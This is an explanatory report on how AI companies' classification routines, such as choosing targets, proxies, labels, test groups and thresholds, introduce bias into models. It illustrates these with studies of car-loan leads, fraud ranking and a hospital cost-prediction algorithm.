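# How classification practices inside AI companies shape bias in their models

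## What classification and bias mean inside an AI company

Classification practices are an organisation's routine ways of sorting people, data, faults or complaints into categories that then guide its work. A routine is a way of doing a task that several people share and repeat, so one engineer's private habit doesn't qualify. Staff at a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) classify constantly, as they decide which complaints count as bias, what a model (a program that has learned its behaviour from examples) should predict, which groups exist in the data, which test counts, and which fault to fix first.

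Researchers have studied this sorting through ethnography and interviews, and their work bears on a dispute about where bias in AI comes from. The usual explanation is that models pick it up from their training data. The rival explanation is that people in the company introduce some of it, or let it through, when they choose the data, divide it into categories and decide how to test the model. Both can be true of the same system, and they are hard to tell apart.

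### Categories that people stop noticing

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999). Bowker and Star studied the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to record causes of death, in the World Health Organization's archives in Geneva. They also attended meetings of American nurses who were drawing up a catalogue of nursing tasks, and examined how South African officials assigned people to races under apartheid.

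Bowker and Star define a classification as a set of boxes, real or metaphorical, into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally the boxes follow consistent principles, never overlap and leave nothing out. Bowker and Star found no working system that met those conditions and doubted that one ever could.

In practice, classification involves compromise. The original disease list had about 200 entries because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. A more detailed list would not obviously have worked better. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million possible combinations on a certificate, and a complete guide to filling in the form would have run to 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors understandably did what was manageable instead. They had favourite categories, which varied by region, and the few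 autopsies performed often disagreed with the code on the form.

People who use a category every day eventually forget that somebody chose it, a process Bowker and Star call naturalization. The category becomes part of the infrastructure, and nobody thinks about it until it fails. The reasons for the original choice may survive in an archive, if anyone kept records, or only in the software.

One of their examples applies almost unchanged to machine learning. A clerk entering data into a medical database thinks of abortion as a crime and leaves it out. A second clerk thinks of it as a routine procedure and enters it. A third person later uses the database to show a court how common abortion is, and can't see that the two clerks' records aren't comparable. In an AI company, annotators, whom companies pay to label or rate data, are in the clerks' position, and the engineer who uses their data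 is in the third person's.

People who fit the categories badly may end up in a residual one such as "other", or officials may force them into a category that contradicts the life they lead. Bowker and Star call the resulting strain "torque" because it twists a person's biography. Their extreme case is apartheid, under which the South African state divided people into four main racial groups, and a person's group determined where they could live, work and go to school. Over 100,000 people formally appealed their classification, and officials rejected most of the appeals.

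Records can also seem to confirm the categories used to create them. If a health system records only physical symptoms and offers only physical treatments, its files will make schizophrenia look like a purely physical illness, whether or not it is one.

We can't infer a model's faults directly from its company's politics. Bowker and Star write that there is "no simple prediction" from the alliances and tensions in an organisation to the classification it produces, or to how people use that classification. They also hold that every category favours some point of view over another, and that this is inescapable and not in itself bad. Showing that a company's categories suit the company is therefore not enough to show bias. The evidence in their book concerns death certificates and race laws, so we would need evidence from people who have looked inside AI companies to tell whether those companies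 work the same way.

### Three kinds of bias, and a wider term

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds according to its source, and these categories are still in use.

Preexisting bias was there in society before anyone wrote a line of code. Image search is a good example, and it comes from two MIT computer scientists, Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. In 2018 women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. A search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would mirror the world accurately and would still repeat a stereotype. (Google changed its results to show more women.)

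Technical bias, in the 1996 sense, comes from the limits of the system itself. If a recruiting program shows ten applicants per screen and breaks ties alphabetically, applicants whose names start with Z will get fewer readers than those whose names start with A, even if nobody is prejudiced.

Emergent bias appears only once people use the system. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), which applies the 1996 scheme to machine learning, draws attention to systems that keep learning from clicks and likes. The users' leanings become new data, which can push later results further in the same direction.

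Confusingly, many people now use "technical bias" to mean any bias built into a system, whatever its origin. This report uses "model bias" for that wider sense, meaning a systematic difference in how a system treats or represents groups, which someone judges unjustified by a stated standard. Whether a difference counts as bias therefore depends on the standard, and practitioners don't agree on one.

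Engineers mostly treat bias as systematic error, which doesn't balance out over many cases the way random error does, according to *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. American courts ask different questions, such as whether someone treated a person less favourably because of race or sex. The guidance adds two categories to this statistical bias, systemic and human. It argues that current remedies concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook institutions. This judgment draws on a literature review, a workshop and conversations with experts, and the guidance doesn't measure how much of the bias in any given system an institution caused.

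### From the aim to the complaint

Suppose a company wants to sell software that helps employers hire. Before anyone can train a model, someone has to turn that aim into a task the model can learn, which researchers call problem formulation. This step already involves deciding how to sort applicants, such as whether to rank them all or screen out the unsuitable ones.

Next the team picks a target variable, the quantity the model will predict. Ideally this would be how well each applicant would do the job, but no file contains that. So the team uses a proxy, a measurable substitute, such as the rating a manager gave each past employee. The team thereby sorts those employees into successes and failures according to their managers' judgment. Suresh and Guttag list proxies with higher stakes, such as arrests in place of crime, or the pain medication a doctor prescribed in place of the patient's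 pain.

Next, someone decides whose records to collect and which facts about each person to keep, and so, in effect, who counts as a normal applicant. A team that gathers data through a smartphone app will under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Often the team uses an existing dataset instead and inherits the classification choices of the people who built it. About 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the picture came from Pakistan or India.

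Each training example also needs a label, the category or value that the model should treat as its correct answer. In the hiring case, the managers' ratings are the labels. In other cases, annotators decide which category each example belongs in and what to do with examples that don't fit any.

Training itself looks like pure mathematics. The computer adjusts the model until its average error on the training examples is as small as it can make it. But an average has weights. If one group supplies 95% of the examples and another supplies 5%, then

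overall error = 0.95 × (error on the first group) + 0.05 × (error on the second group).

In an invented example, a model errs on 2% of a group that makes up 95% of the population and on 20% of the remaining 5%, for an overall error of 2.9%. Halving the error on the small group would greatly help the people in it but take only half a percentage point off the total. This is why a group can fare badly even when the sample matches the population perfectly. The classification decision here is whether to treat everyone as one population. Suresh and Guttag give a medical example in which men and women with similar underlying conditions can show different symptoms, so a single model may suit one sex poorly.

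The same arithmetic applies in testing. An overall accuracy of 97.1% sounds excellent. Disaggregated evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group, would reveal the 20%, but only if someone had listed that group. Choosing which groups and measures to include in the test is also a form of classification.

Most models produce a score, so somebody has to set a threshold. In a hiring tool, the employer sees only applications that score above it, so the threshold directly sorts people into yes and no. At release, managers sort known faults into those that must delay the launch and those that can wait, and they decide which uses to allow. Even so, a judge may interpret a criminal-justice tool's risk score in ways its designers never expected.

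Finally, staff sort people's complaints into categories such as bug, bias or misuse of the product. Bowker and Star retell a story from the sociologist Howard Becker, who had learned from a relative in the business that an airline's clerks called a very angry customer "an irate" and passed the call to a supervisor. Becker rang the airline and calmly said he was an irate. The clerk sputtered, but the call then went unusually smoothly. Ordinary callers didn't know the category existed, though it determined who would deal with them.

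The remedy for bias depends on which of these steps caused it. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable, but collecting more records of women doesn't help him, because his labels are human ratings and the new ratings, from the same source, have the same slant. "The data was biased" can therefore mean that a group had too little data or that someone chose a biased measure as the label. The example only partly supports the company-practice explanation, since the first engineer did need more data. Identifying where bias can enter also doesn't show how often it enters at each point.

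### How researchers see inside

Outsiders can observe very few of these decisions, so what anyone knows about them depends on how the researchers got in.

Ethnography means long first-hand observation of people at work, usually combined with interviews. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), one researcher spent 12 weeks in 2025 as a member of a team building a chatbot to advise teachers, with access to its Slack channels, shared documents and email. During 70.8 hours of observation, she noted decisions and the reasons for them as they happened, including how the team introduced, revised or dropped its criteria for a good answer. Szymanski and colleagues note that most earlier research on how teams build language models relies on recollection or aggregated data. Their team had three developers and worked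 at a university, and the same access may be harder to get at a commercial laboratory.

*Nose to Glass* (2020) argues that researchers should try to observe AI teams inside companies, because building AI is teamwork and interviews with individuals from scattered companies miss what goes on between colleagues from day to day. Until companies let them in, researchers can only look in from outside, as the title suggests. Even with access, researchers who follow the people making the categories tend not to see what those people have left out, a problem Bowker and Star acknowledge in their own field.

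Interviews can cover more companies than an ethnographer could. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) drew on interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 large companies. But interviews collect people's accounts of their work after the fact, and only from those who agree to talk. Many of the people approached for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) declined, some citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Only four of its 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so much of the testimony about engineers comes from colleagues whose job was to change how engineers work. The 12 interviewees in *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) came partly through the researchers' own contacts and partly through referrals, and some left questions unanswered to comply with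 their non-disclosure agreements. The researchers stopped when several interviews in a row turned up nothing new, which is reasonable, though people outside those networks might still have had something new to add.

Some samples are selective by design. For *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), a recruitment agency looked for practitioners who already applied responsible-AI values in their daily work, and found 23 at 10 organisations. That sample suits a study of how such practitioners cope, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how common they are.

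Counting calls for a survey, but respondents choose from answers the researcher wrote beforehand, so a survey is bad at finding categories nobody outside the company has heard of. Confidentiality also limits what others can check. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, withheld its full data because the field is small enough for readers to recognise individual respondents.

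A case study looks at one organisation in depth. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners at a single large technology company, and the researchers cleared the interview plan through their own organisation's review process. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), the first author was also the company's AI governance officer, and eight employees took part in the workshop. The company checked the manuscript for trade secrets but, according to the authors, did not edit or block any findings. Insiders like these see things that an outsider would not, but their interviewees know they are talking to a colleague.

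Nearly all these studies keep the companies anonymous. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024) warns that even a vague description can identify a firm, since Finland, for example, has only so many large multinational telecoms companies. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) therefore describes employers, job titles and even technologies only in general terms. Researchers often have to promise anonymity before anyone will speak to them. But it also prevents a reader who learns how an unnamed company classifies its data from finding the resulting model and testing whether the classification biased it.

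## How engineers and managers define bias

Engineers use the word "bias" in at least five ways. It can mean a statistical property that a developer tunes, a fault in the data, unequal error between groups, a social injustice or a political slant. These meanings overlap, but a complaint that is clearly a bug under one may not be anyone's responsibility under another.

### One filter, five meanings

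A hypothetical social network uses a model to remove abusive posts. In one day, users write 10,000 harmless posts, 9,000 in standard English and 1,000 in a minority dialect. The model wrongly removes 2% of the harmless standard-English posts (180) and 10% of the harmless dialect posts (100), for a total of 280. It also misses 280 abusive posts that day.

A statistician measures bias as the average gap between prediction and truth. If an abusive post counts as 1 and a harmless post as 0, each wrong removal is an error of +1 and each miss is an error of −1, which gives

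bias = (280 × (+1) + 280 × (−1)) / (number of posts) = 0.

The filter is unbiased in this sense because it removes the right number of posts overall, even though some of them are the wrong posts. If it removed too many, an engineer could correct the total by raising the threshold, but the dialect users might still be much worse off than everyone else.

An engineer who thinks of bias as a fault in the data would look at the training examples instead. If the dialect makes up 1% of the harmless examples but 10% of real harmless posts, she has found the fault and can collect more harmless examples in the dialect. If the shares match, she finds no bias to fix, even though a model can perform badly for a small group when the sample mirrors the population exactly. The complaint then goes into another category, such as "hard cases".

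Only people who define bias as unequal error treat the gap between the 2% and 10% error rates as the fault itself. A team could satisfy that definition by making the filter less accurate for everyone else, which wouldn't help dialect users. The definition also relies on the company's rules to determine what counts as an error. Suppose the rules ban certain slurs in any context, and dialect users often quote those slurs when they describe abuse they have suffered. Removing their posts would be correct under the rules, so error rates could be equal across groups while people lost their accounts for reporting racism. Calling that bias requires a standard of justice from outside the rules.

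Political slant raises a similar problem. If the filter removes more posts by one party's supporters, the company has to decide whether a fair filter would remove the same share of each party's posts or make mistakes equally often on each. These standards conflict whenever one side posts more abuse. AI laboratories now write their own definitions of political bias for chatbots. Definitions can also change during a project, as one team's definition of fairness did while it was working on a hiring system.

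### What AI researchers mean by the word

Engineers pick up some of their vocabulary from research papers. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) applies topic modelling to the abstracts of 6,520 AI articles published after 2000 that used the word "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords. In topic modelling, a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each abstract as a mixture of those groups.

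The program produced 39 topics. The researchers ran it three times, kept the 24 topics that came up in every run, and then dropped six of those that were incoherent or had little to do with bias. Two of the researchers had judged the topics independently, and they agreed only 75% of the time on whether a topic was about bias.

The 18 surviving topics fall into four themes: the learning algorithm (five topics), particular applications (six), data (four), and social and ethical questions (three). Jarrahi and colleagues call the conception behind the first two themes technical because it centres on how well the system performs. They call the conception behind the other two sociotechnical because it also includes the people and institutions around the system.

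"Bias" has many technical meanings. In a neural network, a bias is a number that the program adds to a neuron's inputs and adjusts during training. One team tuned these numbers with a search method modelled on grasshoppers to detect network intruders. In magnetic resonance imaging, the "bias field" is a smooth distortion that spoils images, especially those from older scanners. Search-engine researchers sometimes add bias on purpose. Two of them found in 2001 that summaries slanted towards a user's query helped their system choose better extra search terms. Medical researchers, by contrast, want to remove bias before a system is used with patients.

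A search for the word "bias" will find papers that use it in unrelated senses, but that doesn't mean researchers confuse them. The division into technical and sociotechnical is also rough. The data theme is in the sociotechnical half, yet the most representative article for one of its topics is about training neural networks with 8-bit numbers, and for another it is about solving logic problems. So we can't use the topic counts to estimate what share of researchers think of bias as a social matter. But AI ethics was one of the three most prominent topics, which suggests that the social meaning is far from marginal.

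Confusion is more likely when two meanings of bias fit the same system. Researchers on classification algorithms often treat bias as a shortage of examples in the "minority class", their term for any rare category, such as a type of network attack. They repeat the rare examples or generate synthetic ones, which improves accuracy on that category. An engineer trained on such problems could easily see a complaint from a minority of people as another imbalance and use the same remedies. These would help if the only problem were too little data about the group, but they wouldn't correct slanted labels.

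Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, selected 189 papers from ten years of work at four leading venues. They included papers on bias related to human identity or on slanted content, such as political bias. They excluded papers on purely mechanical kinds, such as position bias, where a model's answer depends on where an item appears in its input.

Of those papers, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. The researchers typically said that stereotypes exist and can do harm, then went straight to a mathematical measure. More than half of the 155 appeared in the most recent five years, after a 2020 review of language-processing research had found much the same thing and offered a checklist of questions to help define the term.

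The papers also focused heavily on gender, which featured in 151 of them, compared with 57 for race or ethnicity, 39 for age, 36 for religion and 25 for nationality. Thirty-seven examined the link between gender and occupation, and Ghosh and Wilson note that such work often relies on American employment figures.

A measure of bias is a kind of definition. A researcher who counts how often a model pairs "nurse" with "she" has defined bias narrowly, without arguing for that definition. Anyone who borrows the measure also adopts the researcher's choice of group, but without the reason for it. A company that took all its tests from this literature would be well equipped to find gender stereotypes but could easily miss other prejudices, such as those about caste.

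But we don't know how many companies do that. Only 20 of the 189 papers included recommendations for using their findings in real systems, which Ghosh and Wilson see as a gap between academia and industry. If the gap is as wide as they think, companies may get their definitions from somewhere else. The percentages also depend on the search, since the reviewers screened only the first 250 results for two of the four venues. And both reviews cover published papers, whose authors may use quite different definitions when they build products.

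### Whether engineers believe technology can be biased

About a third of the practising engineers surveyed by the sociologist Erin Cech did not believe that technology could be biased, according to Vinson in *Who is responsible for eliminating technology bias?*, an article for the University of Michigan, where Cech works. Engineers who drew a sharp line between their technical work and questions of society, politics or culture were significantly less likely to recognise bias, and also less likely to think that dealing with it was part of their job.

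Cech had earlier described this outlook as two beliefs, in remarks published by NSPE, an American professional society for engineers. Depoliticization is the belief that cultural and political issues can and should be kept out of technical work. The technical-social dualism is the belief that technical and social skills are separate and mutually exclusive. An engineer who holds both beliefs has few ways to handle a complaint about bias. They can call it an accuracy problem or a misuse of the product, or pass it to someone in communications.

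Students may learn some of this at university. In earlier research, Cech followed engineering students from their first year into their early careers and found that they became less engaged with ethics and public welfare over the course of their degrees. She and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli later found that engineers who had studied these subjects in their core courses were more likely to recognise their responsibilities. Separate electives and workplace training did not have the same association.

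The one-third figure calls for caution because Vinson gives no sample size, no wording for the question and no estimate of how much less likely the separating engineers were to see bias. Vinson also doesn't say how many of the engineers worked on AI. Someone who designs pumps might deny that technology can be biased without ever having thought about a face recognition system. The survey found only an association. Believing that technical work is separate from society might lead people to overlook bias, or both attitudes might come from something else, such as their politics. The University of Michigan's *Erin Cech* page lists Cech's own paper, "When the Watchdogs Look Away", as forthcoming in the journal *Social Forces*.

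The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The interviews suggest that these engineers could readily identify risks such as unfair automated decisions, but that many lacked the authority, incentives or organisational support to address them.

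Cech's result and Manchester's can both be true, since a third of engineers denying bias leaves two-thirds who might recognise it. Teaching engineers a broader definition might help a company if its main problem is that they don't believe in bias, but would change very little if they already know about it and can't act.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, gives the Manchester side weak support. The nine AI practitioners interviewed traced bias to historical inequities, design assumptions that left people out, and organisations that put speed ahead of ethical reflection. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common these views are. Malone-Gawu also began from a theory that treats AI bias as a product of overlapping social hierarchies, so it isn't surprising that the findings fit it. But the interviews do show that some people in the industry already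 define bias socially.

### Whose account of harm counts

Engineers who accept that bias exists may still disagree about what proves it. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, 57 of them men, between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked in companies, but some were open-source contributors, academics or activists. The interviews followed no fixed list of questions, and Widder found participants partly through referrals, so the results can't be used to estimate how common any view or practice is.

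Several people described ethics work as a chore. It came up mostly as paperwork before a release, often a model card (a short document describing what a model is for and how well it works). One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release steps once and had been stuck with them ever since.

Another engineer disliked his organisation's model card because so much of it was "subjective". A colleague with the same card, dataset and model might give different answers. So his team was building tools that would run the model on the data and fill in the card with numbers. He hadn't decided whether a person needed to answer the questions at all. When Widder asked what "ethical AI" brought to mind, he said fairness, and tied it to the definitions in nondiscrimination policy.

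This kind of automation makes the card consistent, but the card leaves out anything the tool doesn't calculate, including harms that nobody has thought to measure yet.

People can also use a lack of data to support an argument. One interviewee belonged to a community that makes high-quality deepfakes, synthetic videos of real people. He wanted an "objective" debate about their harms and benefits. He accepted that perhaps 90% of deepfakes were pornography, but said that nobody knew how many users were making it. He also said that the pornographic deepfakes fell below professional standards, though that may not make them less harmful to the people shown.

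Widder's main example of a first-hand complaint comes from virtual reality. A woman of colour on a development team put on the headset and saw white hands instead of her own. She asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to use the program with one hand, both of which a well-known rival already offered. She first cited papers on how diversity brings users back, because she expected her colleagues to respect that kind of evidence. When that failed, she described her own experience, while worrying that they would attribute it to a quirk of her identity. The team told her that "nobody asked for it" and made the hands grey.

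Widder argues that technology companies grant authority to whatever looks quantified and discount what people know from their own lives. The model-card engineer fits that account well, but the virtual reality case fits it only partly, because the woman cited research as well as her own experience and neither worked. The reason she got was commercial, since "nobody" evidently meant no paying customer. We also have only her side, so we don't know what the feature would have cost. The hands were a design choice in a program that involved no trained model, so the case is evidence of how a team sorts complaints, not of how a model becomes biased.

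One of Widder's own interviews describes a case where personal experience did shape a product. A team building a body-scanning health product tested it on themselves and talked openly about how it felt to see their bodies measured. They knew the scans could worsen some users' worries about their bodies, and they wrote a tutorial to soften the shock. Nobody had to fight for this, perhaps because the experience was the developers' own and agreed with what the team thought customers wanted.

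### The defence of the technical meaning

Engineers have good reasons for defining bias in technical terms, and it would be unfair to conclude that they do so to avoid the subject.

The statistical sense of bias is legitimate, and no learning system could work without some bias. Suppose a program is given the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and has to predict the next one. Infinitely many rules fit those three numbers, and they lead to different predictions. Unless the program favors some rules over others, perhaps because they are simpler, it has no more basis for predicting 8 than 75. Computer scientists call this preference inductive bias. Jarrahi and colleagues quote a 1995 paper making the same point, that without bias every possible future would be equally likely.

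Many other biases are also harmless. Ghosh and Wilson, who are critical of the purely technical view, trace the word to an old term for a slant. They say it entered English through the game of bowls, where an unevenly weighted ball rolls in a curve. They would use "bias" for any leaning and "harm" for the damage it does to people.

The practical argument is that a team can compare 2% with 10% every night and see whether yesterday's change helped, while it has no such test for injustice. Numbers can also protect the person complaining, because they don't depend on how much her colleagues like her. Widder grants that measurement has been powerful, and points out that a study of how face recognition performed by gender and skin type ended up in testimony before the US Congress. The engineer with the model card also had a point, because a customer can't rely on a card if two honest people fill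 it in for the same model and disagree.

*AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) offers a definition that can be used to test this defence. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, it defines a bias as a violation of a symmetry standard, meaning that two things don't match when somebody says they should. All five meanings of bias in the imaginary filter fit this definition. The statistician wants errors in one direction to balance errors in the other, and the data engineer wants the sample to match the population. Someone worried about groups wants their error rates to match. Critics of the rules want people who report abuse to be as free to speak as anyone else, and the party supporters want equal treatment for both sides.

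On this definition, many biases are benign, as the engineers say. Waters and Honenberger identify three main ways an asymmetry becomes a problem. It can misrepresent the world, as when one of four field workers inflates the measurements. It can also treat people unfairly or breach an ideal for how to do the work. For example, someone who always uses a familiar tool has a biased process even when that tool happens to be the best one, because the habit will probably reduce accuracy over many different tasks. The third kind of problem is useful for studying companies because a routine can count as biased before anyone finds a fault in the model.

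Almost everything violates some symmetry, so under this definition, a manager can no longer tell whether to worry when a system is called biased. The difficult question is then which asymmetries are unfair, and people already disagreed about that.

Whether bias in data is acceptable depends on how the data are used, which also weakens the argument from measurement. Waters and Honenberger give the example of a loan model trained on American repayment records from 1931 to 2023, a period when the financial system discriminated against women and people who weren't white. They say the bias is acceptable when the data serve as a record of the past, but may be unfair when a bank uses them to predict who will repay a loan next year. The data are identical in both cases, so the bank can't work out which judgment applies by measuring them. Whoever decides what the data are for settles much of the question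 before anyone measures the bias.

The grey hands illustrate the same difficulty. The original complaint was easy to measure, since anyone could count the skin colours the program offered. Grey hands match nobody's skin, so they remove the difference between white users and everyone else. A team that defined bias as unequal treatment could close the complaint in good faith. The woman who made it wanted a different kind of equality, in which every user could have hands that looked like their own, and a choice of colours would have been just as easy to check.

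## How a business aim becomes the thing a model predicts

Problem formulation happens before there is a model to test for bias. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a bank looking for creditworthy borrowers might decide to predict missed payments. The bank also has to decide which facts about an applicant the model may use.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, explain how the choice of target can produce bias. An employer who wants good salespeople might use a model to predict each applicant's sales. If high sales are more common in one group than another, the model will favour that group. The sales records may also be less accurate for some groups, as when arrests are used to measure crime. Or the available data may predict sales well for one group and badly for another.

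Inaccurate records are especially hard to catch because a team normally tests its model on records from the same source as the training data. A model that has learned to predict arrests will do well on a test that counts arrests, even if arrests are a poor measure of who commits crimes.

Sometimes the business aim itself is the problem. Passi and Barocas describe how American universities predict the size of discount that would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university could spend $20,000 a year on a full scholarship for one poor student, or give $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The second option would bring in the remaining $15,000 a year from each of the four, a total of $240,000 over four years. A perfectly accurate model would only help the university do this more efficiently. Most business aims are vaguer, though, and an observer has to be present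 to see what the company decides to predict.

### How the target follows the data

One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a multi-billion-dollar American internet company, which they call DataVector, from June to November 2017. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. Their case study is about a subsidiary, "CarCorp", which collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had bad credit or little credit history, and sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

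The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to a person the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve their financing.

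The team needed records of dealers' past decisions to do that. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and dealers had little incentive to do so. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting this information. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

They turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in these approvals. Under American law, CarCorp couldn't get a person's exact score without consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that didn't lend money. CarCorp had approximate scores from other firms for about 10% of its leads, and hoped a model could predict the rest. But the firms had divided the scale differently. One might use a range of 476 to 525 where another used 451 to 500, and a model can't learn from categories that overlap.

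Based on market research and some word of mouth, the business analysts then came to think that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get finance. The data scientist could therefore ignore most of the ranges and sort everyone into two classes, above 500 and below.

A good lead now meant a person with a credit score over 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each substitution was reasonable given what the staff knew and could obtain.

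The model never worked. Many people were in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cut-off, and at best the data scientist could separate those above it from those below only slightly better than a coin flip would. Adding free tax statistics for each zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but decided against it because the data scientist couldn't tell whether the data would be useful without paying for them first. Two months later the company halted the project.

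Afterwards a business analyst said the team couldn't predict credit scores around 500 because people with fairly bad credit were hard to tell apart. He said there was one reason for good credit and a thousand for bad. He was explaining a failure to predict scores, although the original aim had been to please car dealers. Within a few months, the project had gone through what Bowker and Star call naturalization, in which people forget that somebody chose a category.

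The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. With matching, someone with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who had approved similar people before. With the 500 rule, that person might never reach a dealer. But matching would also learn any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the 500 rule might send dealers people they had previously overlooked. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously fairer. Which is fairer depends on whether we care more about each person's chance of a loan or about correcting the dealers' prejudices.

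Nobody at CarCorp explicitly debated this. The staff were busy working out whether the data existed, whether the ranges could fit together and whether the Experian data were worth the price. They had to answer those questions to continue, but they didn't have to ask about fairness.

The evidence is limited because there was no finished model to test, and the study has no figures on how either version would have treated different racial groups. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company, but they chose this one because problem formulation was especially prominent in it. An average project may therefore involve less reinvention.

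CarCorp started with an aim and changed it in response to the data, but a company can also receive the data and the aim together. *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development* (2018), by Rodney Sappington and a collaborator, describes a Silicon Valley start-up where Sappington was a senior data scientist in 2014 and 2015. The start-up was developing software to find disease in medical images. A large health insurer offered it billions of transaction records and a problem to solve. The insurer wanted to rank medical practices by their probability of committing fraud, so that it could cut down on unnecessary audits.

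Sappington asked whether the insurer could just as easily use the same ranking to audit more. An executive replied that this would be bad for business, and that the insurer never audited a practice twice in one year. Sappington had worked in a surgical practice that the same insurer had audited twice in a year without finding anything wrong. In Sappington's experience, an innocent mistake in the paperwork could trigger an audit. Paperwork for complex patients contains more mistakes, so a model that treated unusual bills as a sign of fraud might lead doctors to avoid the sickest people.

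That harm is a prediction, and the account doesn't follow the project through to a working model. But the pressure to accept the insurer's question was real: "We needed the data," Sappington writes. The objection came up because one participant happened to have been through the audits.

### Health spending in place of health need

A model can predict a proxy perfectly and still produce bias. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 people, one at each level of health need from 1 to 100. The health system spends 100 per unit of need on people in group A but 70 on people in group B, who find it harder to see a doctor. A hospital uses a model that predicts costs without error, and it offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost above 5,600.

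Group A: 100 × need is above 5,600 when need is above 56, which admits 44 people.

Group B: 70 × need is above 5,600 when need is above 80, which admits 20 people.

The groups are equally sick, but group A gets more than twice as many places as group B. If the hospital gave the 64 places to the people with the greatest need, they would go to everyone with a need of 69 or more, 32 people from each group. The cost rule instead admits 12 people from group A with needs of 57 to 68 and excludes 12 sicker people from group B, with needs of 69 to 80.

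Collecting more data on group B would change nothing, since the model already predicts their costs exactly. Removing group membership from the data wouldn't help either, because the model needs only the costs. A lower threshold would admit more people but leave them in the same wrong order. At a threshold of 4,000, the hospital would admit 60 people from group A and 43 from group B.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed something similar in American hospitals. The researchers studied a commercial program that health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had records from one large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539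 White patients between 2013 and 2015. They could also see the program's inputs and predictions, which outsiders usually can't. The program didn't use race, and it predicted each patient's total medical costs for the year.

The program showed little racial bias in predicting cost. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the extra help, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

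The explanation is that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, discrimination, and a lack of trust in doctors.

Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker than White patients, so on average they cost more ($8,442 against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores. A company that checked only whether its program gave Black patients lower scores would have found the opposite and might have stopped looking before it found the bias.

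The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the group above that cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the replacements relied on patients' actual illnesses, which a program wouldn't have data on when making predictions, so a company shouldn't expect a new target to produce a change that large.

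The researchers also trained three models in the same way on the same patients, still excluding race, and changed only the label each model predicted. Then they looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
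| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

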